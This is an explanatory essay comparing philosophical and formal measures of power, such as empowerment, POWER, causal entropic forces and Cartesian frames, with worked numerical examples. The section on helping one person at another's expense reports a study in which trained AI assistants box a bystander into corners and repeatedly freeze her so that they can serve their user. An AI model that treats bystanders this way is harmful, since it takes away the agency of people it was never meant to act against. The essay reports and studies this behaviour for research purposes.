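Lukes and Haglund mainly criticize Dowding's claim that capitalists often enjoy systematic luck. Dowding thinks luck and power differ empirically, since a group that is merely lucky won't be able to respond when someone challenges its interests. Lukes and Haglund answer that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how capitalists behave. They add that luck of this kind explains nothing. Capitalists have more power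 in some countries than in others, and in Scandinavia, for example, political choices account for the difference.

They also complain that Dowding gives a snapshot. Workers may fail to organise because of laws and sackings that earlier employers brought about, and they think it is a mistake to attribute this to the workers' own circumstances. A fixed set of strategies is also a snapshot. It shows that workers don't organise but not why, so the employer has the same POWER whether the workers are indifferent or frightened. That seems acceptable in a measure of how much power the employer has now, since people can inherit power as well as build it. The history matters more for deciding whom to blame. It also matters more for predicting how the workers would respond if the employer cut their wages, which a single set of present actions doesn't reveal.

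Lukes and Haglund also point out that powerful people can influence what others want. Averaging over many goals partly protects POWER from this problem, as it does in the case of the contented prisoner. If an employer persuades a worker to want exactly what he offers, her POWER stays the same.

### Getting one's way without acting

Abizadeh accepts Barry's distinction but thinks Barry and Dowding draw the line in the wrong place. He defines *agential power* as power that works through a person's intentional actions, and *elicitory power* as power that gets a person what they favour without any such action. Elicitory power is *structural* when the person has it because of their position in a social structure.

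Abizadeh gives several versions of an example in which a mafia godfather's henchmen anticipate his wishes. In one, the henchmen fear his revenge, and a critic could say that his real power is his ability to punish them. To meet this objection, Abizadeh describes an old godfather who can't leave his bed or punish anyone. His men have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else, so what happens still depends on what he wants.

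This dependence distinguishes elicitory power from benefiting. A person with a reliable supply of clean water benefits from the system because she always gets the water she wants. But she has no power over what it supplies, because the taps would still run with water if she wanted kombucha.

In a more doubtful case, a small businessman wants low taxes but can't move because of family duties. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other business owners would leave if it didn't. Abizadeh says this businessman has structural power too, although neither his actions nor his wants have any effect. If the economy changed so that businesses needed educated workers, he and the others would all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise taxes, so policy follows his preferences as they change.

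But the outcome follows his preferences only because they vary along with everyone else's. If he alone came to favour high taxes, taxes would stay low. So by the test of what would happen if he favoured something else, he looks more like Mexico than like the godfather. Abizadeh would reply that this man's position makes the match between his preferences and the outcome systematic. That is a good reason to expect him to keep doing well, but a weaker reason to call him powerful.

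The measures treat these cases as follows:

| Case | Abizadeh's verdict | Empowerment | Multi-agent POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old godfather whose men guess his wishes | Power | 0 | High |
| Businessman who can't move | Power | 0 | High |
| Committee member who happens to agree with the decider | No power | 0 | High |
| User of a clean water supply | No power | 0 | High only if the goals include little besides water |

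Empowerment is 0 throughout because nothing depends on what these people do. Voting indices also leave out the godfather, since they count only what a voter's own vote can change. Multi-agent POWER can include him if the henchmen's types carry information about his, so that they tend to do what he would like. If he has three equally likely wishes and they guess right 90% of the time, his POWER is 0.9 even though he does nothing. But the model includes only the statistical link between their types and his, so his score is the same whether they respond to his wishes, share his position or agree with him by chance.

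One could separate the cases by changing what one person wants and letting other people's wants change only in response. The godfather would still get his way because his men would notice the change, but the businessman and the committee member would not get theirs. This test disagrees with Abizadeh about the businessman but keeps what is most convincing about the godfather. It requires a model of who can find out what other people want, which none of the single-agent measures contains.

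### Helping one person at another's expense

So far, other agents' behaviour has been treated as part of an agent's surroundings. One way to measure power-over is by how much one agent's behaviour changes another's score. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, do this for an AI assistant that helps one person while a bystander shares the same space. They define *bystander disempowerment* as the discounted sum, over an episode, of the drop in the bystander's empowerment when the trained assistant replaces one that acts at random.

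After such a fall, the bystander may still be able to end up in all the same places, because someone else moves her there or clears the way. A count of the states she could end up in would then show no loss, but empowerment does show one, because less of what happens depends on her own actions.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids, each five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears somewhere else once they reach it. The assistant can shift boxes that block the way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 grids for each type of assistant:

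| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on it. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and so freeing her brought no benefit. Goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as interference, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment already expected her to move at random.

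Some of these percentages are less alarming than they look, because the definition counts any fall, however small. If training an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's empowerment, about half of the grids would show a fall. Most of the figures are near that level, and the two lowest suggest that a more capable assistant that maximises the user's empowerment usually leaves the bystander no worse off than a random one would. The 96% is far above half, and it comes from pursuing a goal, not from maximising empowerment. Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects the figures, because a random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, which an absent one never would.

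The study also uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under a given way of behaving instead of the maximum over all ways. This is easier to estimate, but it brings back the dependence on habits.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 grids where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Adding the scores also assumes that the same amount of empowerment is worth as much to one person as to the other, even if one would use it to reach her goal and the other to rearrange boxes.

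## Power in physical systems: noise, energy and entropy

Every measure so far requires somebody to specify the states and probabilities. A LessWrong commenter, replying to the search for a prior over goals, hoped to find something less arbitrary in physics. Power presumably "has a definition in terms of physical concepts", the commenter wrote, since otherwise it would be hard to explain how we recognise it in our world. They suggested starting with a group of physics papers that treat single particles as agents. As the commenter remembered these papers, our probability distribution over a particle tends towards maximum entropy, which can be seen as the particle seeking as many options as it can.

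Empowerment is the easiest of the measures to apply to a physical body, because communications engineers had already worked out the mathematics of signals in noise.

### Pushing a trolley

Suppose an agent pushes a trolley along a straight track. A push of strength $a$ leaves the trolley at position $ga + z$. The *gain* $g$ is the distance a push of strength 1 moves the trolley, and $z$ is a random error from bumps in the track and imprecise readings. The error follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance $N$. The agent can push in either direction, but the average squared strength of its pushes can't exceed a limit $P$. Engineers call $P$ a power limit, but they mean power in watts rather than influence, so "effort" is a less ambiguous word here.

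A Gaussian quantity with variance $v$ has an entropy of $\frac12 \log_2(2\pi e v)$. For this kind of effort limit, the agent does best to draw its pushes from a Gaussian distribution too. The trolley's position then has a variance of $g^2P + N$. Once we know the push, only the error is left, with a variance of $N$. Subtracting the two entropies gives the channel capacity:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac12 \log_2\big(2\pi e\,(g^2P + N)\big) - \tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac12 \log_2\left(1 + \frac{g^2P}{N}\right).$$

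The fraction $g^2P/N$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If it is 15, the agent's empowerment is $\frac12 \log_2 16 = 2$ bits, the same as that of an agent that can reliably choose among four rooms. A third bit would need a ratio of 63, so each extra bit roughly quadruples the effort required.

The 2 bits are again a rate over many pushes, but a single push can pick out one of four positions fairly reliably. If the agent aims at one of four evenly spaced targets, as far apart as its effort allows, the trolley ends up nearest to the intended target about 94% of the time.

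The formula needs both noise and a limit on effort to keep empowerment finite. As Salge and colleagues point out, an exact position is a number with infinitely many digits, so an agent that could set and read it perfectly would have infinite empowerment. Empowerment would also be infinite if the agent could push with unlimited force, because it could space its targets so widely that errors would never make one look like another. Real bodies have noise and limited strength, which favours the physical version, but whoever uses the formula still has to specify how much of each there is.

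### Sharing effort between directions

Most bodies can move in more than one way, and one push may affect several things at once. As long as the response is linear, a change of coordinates turns the problem into a set of independent channels like the trolley's. Each channel $i$ has its own gain $g_i$ and noise $N_i$. Writing $\lambda_i$ for $g_i^2/N_i$, the agent's empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{P_1 + P_2 + \dots \,\le\, P} \; \sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2(1 + \lambda_i P_i),$$

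where $P_i$ is the effort it spends on channel $i$. The gain enters as a square because doubling it quadruples the variance of the result. Salge and colleagues print the formula with the gain itself in place of its square, which would give different numbers.

Engineers call the method for dividing the effort among channels *water-filling*, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel whose floor is lowest where the channel is best. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives each channel's share as $P_i = \max(w - 1/\lambda_i,\, 0)$, with the level $w$ chosen so that the shares add up to $P$.

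Suppose the trolley can also move sideways, where the same push takes it only half as far. With a noise variance of 1 in both directions, $\lambda$ is 1 forwards and 1/4 sideways. If the agent has 15 units of effort, the first 3 all go into the forward direction, because up to that point a little more forward effort is worth more than starting to push sideways. From then on both directions repay effort equally, and the other 12 units split evenly. The forward channel ends up with 9 units and the sideways channel with 6:

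$$\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + 9) + \tfrac12 \log_2\left(1 + \tfrac{6}{4}\right) \approx 1.66 + 0.66 = 2.32 \text{ bits}.$$

Being able to move sideways adds only 0.32 bits. It would add 1.12 bits if a separate motor with 15 units of its own drove the sideways movement. This seems right, because someone who can do two things but has the time or strength for only one gains little power from the second. A plain count of options doesn't reflect this.

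The effort limit can also change which of two positions gives the agent more power. For example, an agent might control one direction with a gain of 2 in the first position, and two directions with a gain of 1 each in the second. With 6 units of effort, the first position gives 2.32 bits and the second gives 2. With 30 units, the first gives 3.46 bits and the second gives 4. Salge and colleagues found such reversals for a pendulum driven by a motor. Hanging straight down is a position of low empowerment when the motor is weak, but it can become a local maximum when the motor is stronger, and a controller that seeks empowerment may then leave the pendulum there. They take this to mean that weak agents need well-chosen positions because, unlike strong agents, they can't reach whatever they want from almost anywhere.

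So a position has no amount of power apart from the strength of whoever occupies it. This is compatible with the ordinary idea of power, but the details of the limit are harder to defend. Salge and colleagues say they limit the average square of the pushes only because it makes the problem solvable. They think a fixed range of accelerations would be more natural for a robot arm, but they knew of no way to compute the capacity directly under such a limit.

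### What the linear calculation leaves out

A pendulum doesn't respond linearly to large pushes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes the usual solution, which is a linear approximation. The method calculates how the body would move if the agent did nothing, and how small pushes along the way would change the result. It then assumes Gaussian pushes, adds Gaussian noise to the sensor, and applies water-filling.

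*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) used this method to control a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The controller looked half a second ahead and always chose the push that led to the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, brought it upright, and then held it there with very small pushes. The controller was given no reward for keeping the pendulum upright, but did so because that is the position where a small push makes the most difference half a second later.

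That sensitivity is only part of control, because an upright pendulum also magnifies disturbances. Let $G$ be the amount by which a position magnifies a push, $W$ the variance of random disturbances to the push, and $Z$ the variance of the sensor's error. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$\frac{G^2 P}{G^2 W + Z}.$$

If the sensor were perfect, $Z$ would be 0 and the ratio would be $P/W$ in every position, upright or hanging. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore say that one must include the sensor's error to compare positions. The upright position's advantage depends on both how the pendulum moves and how finely the agent reads the result.

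The method also measures control around a future in which the agent applies no steady push. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that water-filling adjusts only the spread of the pushes and leaves their average at zero. If an agent could reach a much more controllable position by pushing steadily in one direction, the method doesn't count this towards its power until it is nearly there. The paper proposes letting the average vary too.

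Other agents count as noise in the formula. Suppose the trolley's ratio is 15 when the agent is alone, with a noise variance of 1. If a second person pushes the same trolley for their own reasons and adds 4 to the variance, the ratio falls to $15/5 = 3$ and the agent's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* builds its method on this idea, recalculating each agent's pushes against everyone else's until no agent can gain by changing. In its simulations, two linked pendulums of unequal strength settled into a pattern of dominance, while two of similar strength cooperated. Treating other people as noise is a large simplification because it ignores the possibility of asking someone to help push.

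### Empowerment per joule

None of these calculations includes the energy that the pushes use. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, criticise empowerment and several related quantities for this omission. They prefer a ratio that divides the predictability a whole system gains by physical work. But predictability isn't a measure of control, since a prisoner's whereabouts are very predictable even though the prisoner has little control over them.

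Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, keep empowerment in the numerator. Their *empowerment per joule* is the highest ratio an agent can achieve between the information its actions carry and the energy they are expected to use:

$$\eta = \sup_{p(a)} \frac{I(A; O)}{\mathbb{E}[c(A)]}.$$

Here $O$ is what the agent later observes and $c$ is the energy cost in joules.

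The result depends heavily on which energy is counted. By default, Takahashi and Hayashi count all the energy used within a stated boundary, including energy for sensing, computing, communication and movement. They say the efficiency of a robot's motors shouldn't be presented as that of the whole agent, because the motors may use little energy compared with the computer that decides how to run them. The alternative is to count only the energy used above some baseline, such as standing idle. Actions that use no energy above the baseline then have to be excluded, because if waiting and some other action both use none but have different results, the agent gets information for no counted energy and the ratio is infinite.

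The trolley shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose each unit of effort takes 1 joule, so a ratio of 15 takes 15 joules. The agent then gets 2 bits for 15 joules, or 0.13 bits per joule. With only 3 joules it gets 1 bit, or 0.33 bits per joule, and as its pushes weaken towards zero, the figure rises towards 0.72. By this standard the most efficient agent is one that does almost nothing. Now suppose the trolley and the agent's strength stay the same, but merely being switched on uses 1 joule. The agent is then most efficient when using 1.7 joules for pushing, which gives it about 0.27 bits per joule.

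An agent also doesn't necessarily lose all the energy it uses. If it pushes a trolley uphill, it can get some of that energy back when the trolley rolls down. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore separate the energy an agent consumes into the heat it gives off, the change in its internal energy, the work it does on things outside the boundary, and the energy it stores for later. Only the heat appears in the thermodynamic limits.

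### Landauer's bound

The best known of these limits comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of memory in surroundings at temperature $T$ gives off at least $k_B T \ln 2$ joules of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures.

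Takahashi and Hayashi use that number as a benchmark for empowerment per joule, but they don't prove that it limits control. They argue that an agent which acts repeatedly has to restore its memory and machinery to a standard condition each time, and that this takes roughly the amount of energy given by Landauer's principle. They derive a bound only for learning, and only if they count everything the agent uses up. To show why everything must be counted, they describe an agent supplied with blank memory from outside. If it works slowly enough, it can copy any number of bits into that memory while giving off arbitrarily little heat. That heat doesn't include the energy used outside the agent to blank the memory.

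*Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels* (Freitas, Harunari and Esposito, 2026) reports that people long took the signal power in the Gaussian formula as evidence that sending information must use up energy. Landauer pointed out that a sender need not lose that energy as heat, and argued that there is no minimum amount of energy that communication must use up. The effort limit $P$ in the trolley's formula is therefore not a thermodynamic quantity, even when it is measured in joules.

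Freitas and colleagues do find a minimum for a large family of channels. They assume that each input leads the output to settle into a steady state, that the sender holds the input until this has happened, and that it then switches to the next input suddenly. With information measured in natural units, of which one bit contains $\ln 2$, the average entropy produced each time is at least

$$\Sigma \ge k_B\, I.$$

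This equals Landauer's limit for each bit. Every useful channel of this kind uses more energy than that, and at least twice as much when the inputs make only a slight difference to the output.

They also found that the way to send the most information per unit of entropy differs from the way to send the most information overall. Switching between inputs produces some of the entropy, so the most efficient sender may repeat one input nearly all the time, even if both inputs are equally good. An agent at the hub that did this would nearly always take the same door. Efficiency in this sense is a poor measure of how much the agent could do if it wanted to.

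At the scale of rooms and doors, these limits are far too weak to stop an agent from entering a room. At Landauer's rate, the hub's 1.58 bits would require about $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If opening a door takes one joule, the agent uses more than $10^{20}$ times that amount.

Takahashi and Hayashi describe their figures as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". The ratio can be used to compare two robots at the same task if both have the same boundary, baseline, time limit and precision of readings, but it doesn't show which of two agents has more power. A prisoner who can set his ten lamps using 1 joule gets 10 bits per joule, while an agent at the hub that uses 10 joules to open a door gets 0.16.

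They recommend reporting a curve of an agent's highest possible empowerment at each energy budget, either alongside the ratio or in place of it. This curve is more useful than the ratio for measuring power because it describes what an agent could do with the energy it has, so two agents with the same efficiency but different budgets get different values. It doesn't solve the problem with the lamps, however, because it still measures bits.

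### Causal entropic forces

The commenter's particles that seek options appear in Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, or at least that paper fits the description well. Physicists already speak of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have many more ways to be crumpled than to be straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the idea to futures. Instead of counting the arrangements a system could be in now, they measure the variety of paths it could follow over a period $\tau$, starting from its present state $x(0)$:

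$$S_c = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\, \ln \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\, \mathcal{D}x(t).$$

The integral runs over every possible path $x(t)$, so $S_c$ is the entropy of the whole path. The force pushes the system in whichever direction raises this entropy fastest:

$$F = T_c\, \nabla S_c.$$

The constant $T_c$, which they call a causal path temperature, sets the strength of the push.

For example, a walker in a corridor of five squares moves one square left or right at random at each step, but from either end it can only go back. Over two steps, a walker that starts in the middle has four equally likely paths, so its path entropy is 2 bits. From the next square on either side, the entropy is 1.5 bits, because half the time the walker reaches the end and has only one possible move at the second step. From an end square, it is 1 bit. The entropy rises towards the middle, so the force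 pushes the walker there.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a particle in a box, and the force likewise drove it to the centre. In a second simulation, the force made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle, so more futures are open to it. In two further simulations, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a tube to free a third, and two discs pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only if the force was strong compared with the energies involved and was calculated over a long enough stretch of the future. For the pole, that stretch had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through half a circle.

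Ordinary particles don't behave like this. Ball (2013) noted that there was no real reason why the particles should obey such a force and that the researchers had simply imposed it. Wissner-Gross and Freer contrast their particle with one that merely diffuses. The diffusing particle's average position drifts towards the centre of the box, but its most likely position stays where it started. Our uncertainty about where it is grows, but nothing steers it towards places with more options.

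*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the idea to groups of animals and explicitly presents the principle as a claim about our knowledge. We assume that we are as uncertain as possible about which path an agent will take, and work out what this implies for its next move. This may predict animals' behaviour well. But an observer's uncertainty about a particle isn't a property of the particle, and it would be odd if someone gained power because we lost track of them.

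### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula doesn't even produce the force in the simplest examples. His argument takes time in small steps. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over where the system might be by then. At each step the system moves in a predictable way and receives a random Gaussian kick. The predictable motion determines where the bell curve is centred but not how wide it is, and entropy depends only on the width. In one dimension, with kicks of variance $\nu$, every step contributes $\frac12 \ln(2\pi e \nu)$, up to the factor $k_B$. Over $n$ steps the total is

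$$S_c = \frac{n}{2} \ln(2\pi e \nu).$$

The starting point doesn't appear in this formula. If the kicks have the same variance everywhere, a hanging pole and an upright one have exactly the same path entropy. Path entropy doesn't increase in any direction, so the force is zero.

This argument doesn't apply to the five-square corridor, because the walker's next step isn't random at the corridor's ends. Kappen agrees that walls could matter if they absorbed the paths that hit them, but then the walls would account for all of the interesting behaviour. The published examples have elastic walls, which don't reduce the variety of paths, because a path that bounces off one is the mirror image of a path that continues straight on.

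Making the steps ever smaller doesn't help, because the path entropy then becomes infinite. One can replace it with a *relative* entropy, which measures how much the system's motion differs from some reference motion. If $u$ is the difference between the two predictable parts, the relative entropy in one dimension is

$$K = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \frac{u^2}{\nu}\, dt\right],$$

where $T$ is how far ahead one looks. This can depend on the starting point. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't say what the reference motion is, and different choices give different forces.

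Kappen allows that the tool and string puzzles might work if the entropy covers only some of the moving parts, since his calculation doesn't apply to a partial description. He doesn't think this would work for the particle or the pole. His objection doesn't change the simulation results, but it means that the formula as stated doesn't explain them.

A later model avoids the problem by making the randomness depend on the state. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent chooses its actions to maximise the entropy of its future actions and states. In one test, the agent controls a cart with a pole balanced on it. The run ends if the cart hits a border or the pole tips more than 36 degrees, and the agent can then gain no more entropy. The agent learned to keep the pole up while continually swinging it from side to side. An agent rewarded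 only for staying within the same limits held the pole nearly still. The swinging agent keeps its options open partly by constantly using them. Measuring power by the entropy of what an agent actually does would therefore commit the exercise fallacy.

### Control and mere variety

Although path entropy and empowerment can lead to the same behaviour, they measure different things. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) notes that researchers have reported agents moving to the centre of a box under both, because the centre affords more options. The definition of mutual information shows how the two are related. Rearranged, it splits the entropy of the future into two parts:

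$$H(S') = I(A; S') + H(S' \mid A).$$

Only the first part, the variety that the agent's actions account for, is control. In the following cases, an agent with several actions chooses among them with equal probability, and all values are in bits:

| Situation | Entropy of the future | Information from actions | Entropy left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with reliable doors | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Hub with doors that work 90% of the time | 1.58 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
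| Hub where every door leads to a random room | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Cell with ten lamps on switches | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cell with ten lamps that flicker at random | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Particle equally likely to drift to any of 1,024 places | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bare cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drifting particle could end up in many places but has no control over which. If entropy measured power, the particle would have far more power than the agent at the hub. The three hubs would also give the agent equal power, although at one of them it has no control over where it goes. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropy could provide a physical definition of wealth, but this has the same problem. Someone whose savings depend on a coin toss has a more varied future than someone with the same savings in the bank, but is hardly richer.

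Noise can raise entropy while reducing the agent's control. When the trolley's noise variance rises from 1 to 5, its position becomes less predictable and the entropy rises by 0.16 bits, but the agent's control falls from 2 bits to 1. A measure based on entropy would count this loss of control as a small gain in power.

The information is also a better physical measure than the entropy of a continuous position, because it doesn't depend on the unit of length. Measured in metres, the trolley's final position might have an entropy of 4.05 bits, of which 2.05 remain once we know the push. In millimetres both figures are about 10 bits higher, but the information, which is the difference between them, is still 2 bits.

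Tiomkin and colleagues build this correction into the causal entropic force. Their "kicked" version lets the agent choose a single push at the start and measures how much information that push carries about the whole path that follows, which excludes variety the agent can't influence. In their simulation, the corrected force swung the pendulum up too, in about 10 seconds. It also avoids Kappen's objection, because the effect of a push can depend on the starting point even when the noise doesn't. But the measure covers only the first push. In a building where the agent picks one of two anterooms and then one of two final rooms, it would give 1 bit, although the agent has two free choices.

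The commenter's suggestion therefore also requires us to specify which events are the agent's actions. Given a description of a particle's states, the spread of its possible futures is physical, but how much of that spread counts as control depends on this choice. For example, air molecules constantly knock a speck of dust about. If we count those knocks as part of the surroundings, the speck has no control over where it drifts. If we counted them as its actions, they would account for its whole path, and the leftover entropy would be zero. The identity holds in both cases, and the equations of motion for the dust and the air are the same.

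## What physics leaves open: the agent's boundary and the choice of states

A complete physical description of a building would give the position and motion of every particle in it and the laws those particles follow. To compute an agent's power, someone would also have to say which arrangements of particles count as the same state, which particles belong to the agent, and what else the agent could have done.

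### The smashed vase

Suppose a vase can stand on any of 100 floor tiles. If it breaks into 20 pieces and each piece can lie on any tile, the pieces have $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ possible arrangements, compared with 100 for the whole vase. But the owner of the whole vase can do more. She can put flowers in it, sell it or smash it, while someone who owns only the pieces can't turn them back into a vase.

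POWER ranks the two owners correctly, because the owner of the whole vase can always smash it and arrange the pieces. But the size of her lead depends on the list of states. Suppose there are four states (the vase holds flowers, stands empty, is sold or is in pieces), each with an independent uniform reward. An owner who can choose any of the four and keep it scores 4/5, and the owner of the pieces scores 1/2. If each tile arrangement has its own reward instead, both owners score almost exactly 1, and owning the whole vase adds only about $10^{-78}$. A smashed arrangement is best for all but about one in $10^{38}$ random goals, so an optimal agent would nearly always smash the vase.

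This assumes the owner can put every piece where she likes. Nobody has that kind of control over atoms, and without it independent rewards cause a different problem. Suppose each room behind the hub has $10^{20}$ equally likely microscopic arrangements, and the agent can choose the room but not the arrangement. The value of a room is then an average of $10^{20}$ independent rewards, which is very close to 1/2. The hub's advantage over the cell shrinks from 1/4 to about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

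Another problem is that, in classical mechanics, two different microscopic states never evolve into the same one. A prisoner who tries the first door instead of the second warms a different handle and stirs the air differently. Each of his three actions therefore has its own microscopic result, just as each had its own history when goals covered whole histories. If each result has an independent reward, the cell's one-step score is 3/4, the same as the hub's.

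### Which differences to ignore

*Coarse-graining* means grouping many detailed states into one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents it by a function $p : W \to V$ that assigns each detailed world in $W$ to a coarser world in $V$. For example, $V$ might record that Amy had a sandwich for lunch but not the colour of her socks. The mathematics works for any such function, so we need some other reason to prefer one grouping to another.

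One could group states by what the agent can sense. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, points out that the part of the world we belong to interacts with the rest through relatively few quantities, and that these define a coarse-graining. Takahashi and Hayashi similarly recommend that measures of how much an agent has learned merge versions of an environment that look the same to the agent, partly so that nobody can raise a score by adding irrelevant detail.

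An agent may still sense differences that don't matter. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, found this with a simulated maze in which an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the cue shows which. An agent that goes left or right has to stay there. In their version, the agent observes only cheese, a shock, or a sign pointing left or right. Going left and going right then lead to the same mix of observations, so the agent starts with 1 bit of one-step empowerment. A standard software version of the maze also lets the agent observe its position, which makes 24 possible observations. Left and right then look different, so the agent has the maximum of 1.58 bits from the start.

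Another possibility is to group states that the agent can't choose between. This would merge the microscopic arrangements of a room, since an agent can enter the room but can't select one of them. The rule needs some care, because working out what the agent controls already requires a list of states. It also keeps separate any states the agent can choose between, including the settings of a prisoner's lamps.

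We can also group states by what matters to the agent's goals. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses whether to ask for chocolate at a place that has either apples or oranges and may also have chocolate. If we record which food the person eats, there are four relevant situations. If we record only how much they enjoy it, and they like apples and oranges equally, the type of fruit no longer matters and two situations remain. Wilson and colleagues propose a similar change to empowerment, so that it would count only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. In the maze, these are cheese and shocks but not position, and the starting value goes back to 1 bit.

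Of these three groupings, only the one based on goals handles the vase well. An owner with good eyesight and some patience can see where the pieces lie and move them, so grouping by sensing or control leaves her with $10^{40}$ arrangements. Grouping by goals makes them all one state because hardly anyone cares how the pieces lie. But an archaeologist might, so the choice of states again depends on which goals someone in the agent's position could reasonably have.

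### Where the agent ends

The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that we may treat a stick someone is holding as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same is true of bank accounts and employees. To see how much the choice of boundary matters, we need a model that doesn't fix it in advance.

A *Cartesian frame* is such a model. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a talk that preceded the paper, illustrates this with an umbrella:

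| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | wet day, umbrella | dry day, umbrella |
| Leave it at home | wet day, no umbrella | dry day, no umbrella |

The rows are the agent's options, and the columns are the environment's. A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", is the set $S$ of worlds where it holds. If $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in environment $e$, then:

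- The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside it: there is an $a$ such that $a \cdot e \in S$ for every $e$.
- The agent can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it: there is an $a$ such that $a \cdot e \notin S$ for every $e$.
- The agent *controls* $S$ if it can do both.

The woman in the table controls whether she has an umbrella but not whether it rains. If she can see the weather before deciding, she also controls whether she has an umbrella exactly when she needs one. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a post that sets out the theory, redraws the boundary around the same four worlds. We can count the properties each agent controls, although Garrabrant doesn't propose this count as a measure of power:

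| Agent | Properties controlled |
|---|---|
| Bystander with no options | 0 |
| Woman who decides before seeing the weather | 2 |
| Woman who sees the weather first | 4 |
| Woman and weather combined | 14 |

The combined agent controls every property except the one that holds in all four worlds and the one that holds in none. The numbers therefore depend heavily on what we include in the agent. But if we move something from the environment into the agent, the agent can still ensure everything it could before, by choosing the same option as before and any option for the new part.

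The definitions are all-or-nothing, which is a weakness. Garrabrant adds a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the woman is born. She then controls nothing, because she can't prevent any property that holds in the meteor world and can't ensure any property that doesn't. The meteor's likelihood makes no difference, because a Cartesian frame contains no probabilities, but a 1% chance of a meteor lowers her empowerment only from 1 bit to 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work.

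Suppose an agent can take either of two doors, and an employee operates a switch that swaps the rooms behind them. If the employee is part of the surroundings and sets the switch at random, the agent's empowerment is 0. If we treat the two as one agent, its empowerment is 1 bit. But if the employee always sets the switch as the agent instructs, the agent has 1 bit even when we draw the boundary around it alone, because giving an instruction is one of its actions. So whether we count the employee as part of the agent matters much less when the employee is obedient.

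Both numbers are correct for the disobedient employee, but they describe different agents, since one is the power of a person and the other is the power of a pair. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss corporations in this way, describing a sales department as both an agent and part of a larger one. Someone who asks how powerful a company director is may mean the director or the company, and the ordinary meaning of "power" allows either.

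Careless modelling of a tool can also change the calculated empowerment. The agent discussed earlier has 2 bits of empowerment over a trolley. If a lever doubles the distance each push moves the trolley, the agent's empowerment rises to 2.97 bits. We can instead treat the lever as part of the agent, so that the agent's actions are movements of the lever's far end. These movements are twice as large, so the limit on their average square has to be four times as high, and the empowerment is still 2.97 bits. A modeller who redraws the boundary but leaves the limit unchanged gets 2 bits, which leaves out the lever's effect.

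### Is anything an agent in itself?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that we have to make four choices before we can say whether something is an agent. We have to choose its boundary, the causal variables that show whether it is the source of its own actions, a test of whether it meaningfully pursues a goal, and the changes in behaviour that count as adapting. They call these four choices together a *reference frame*.

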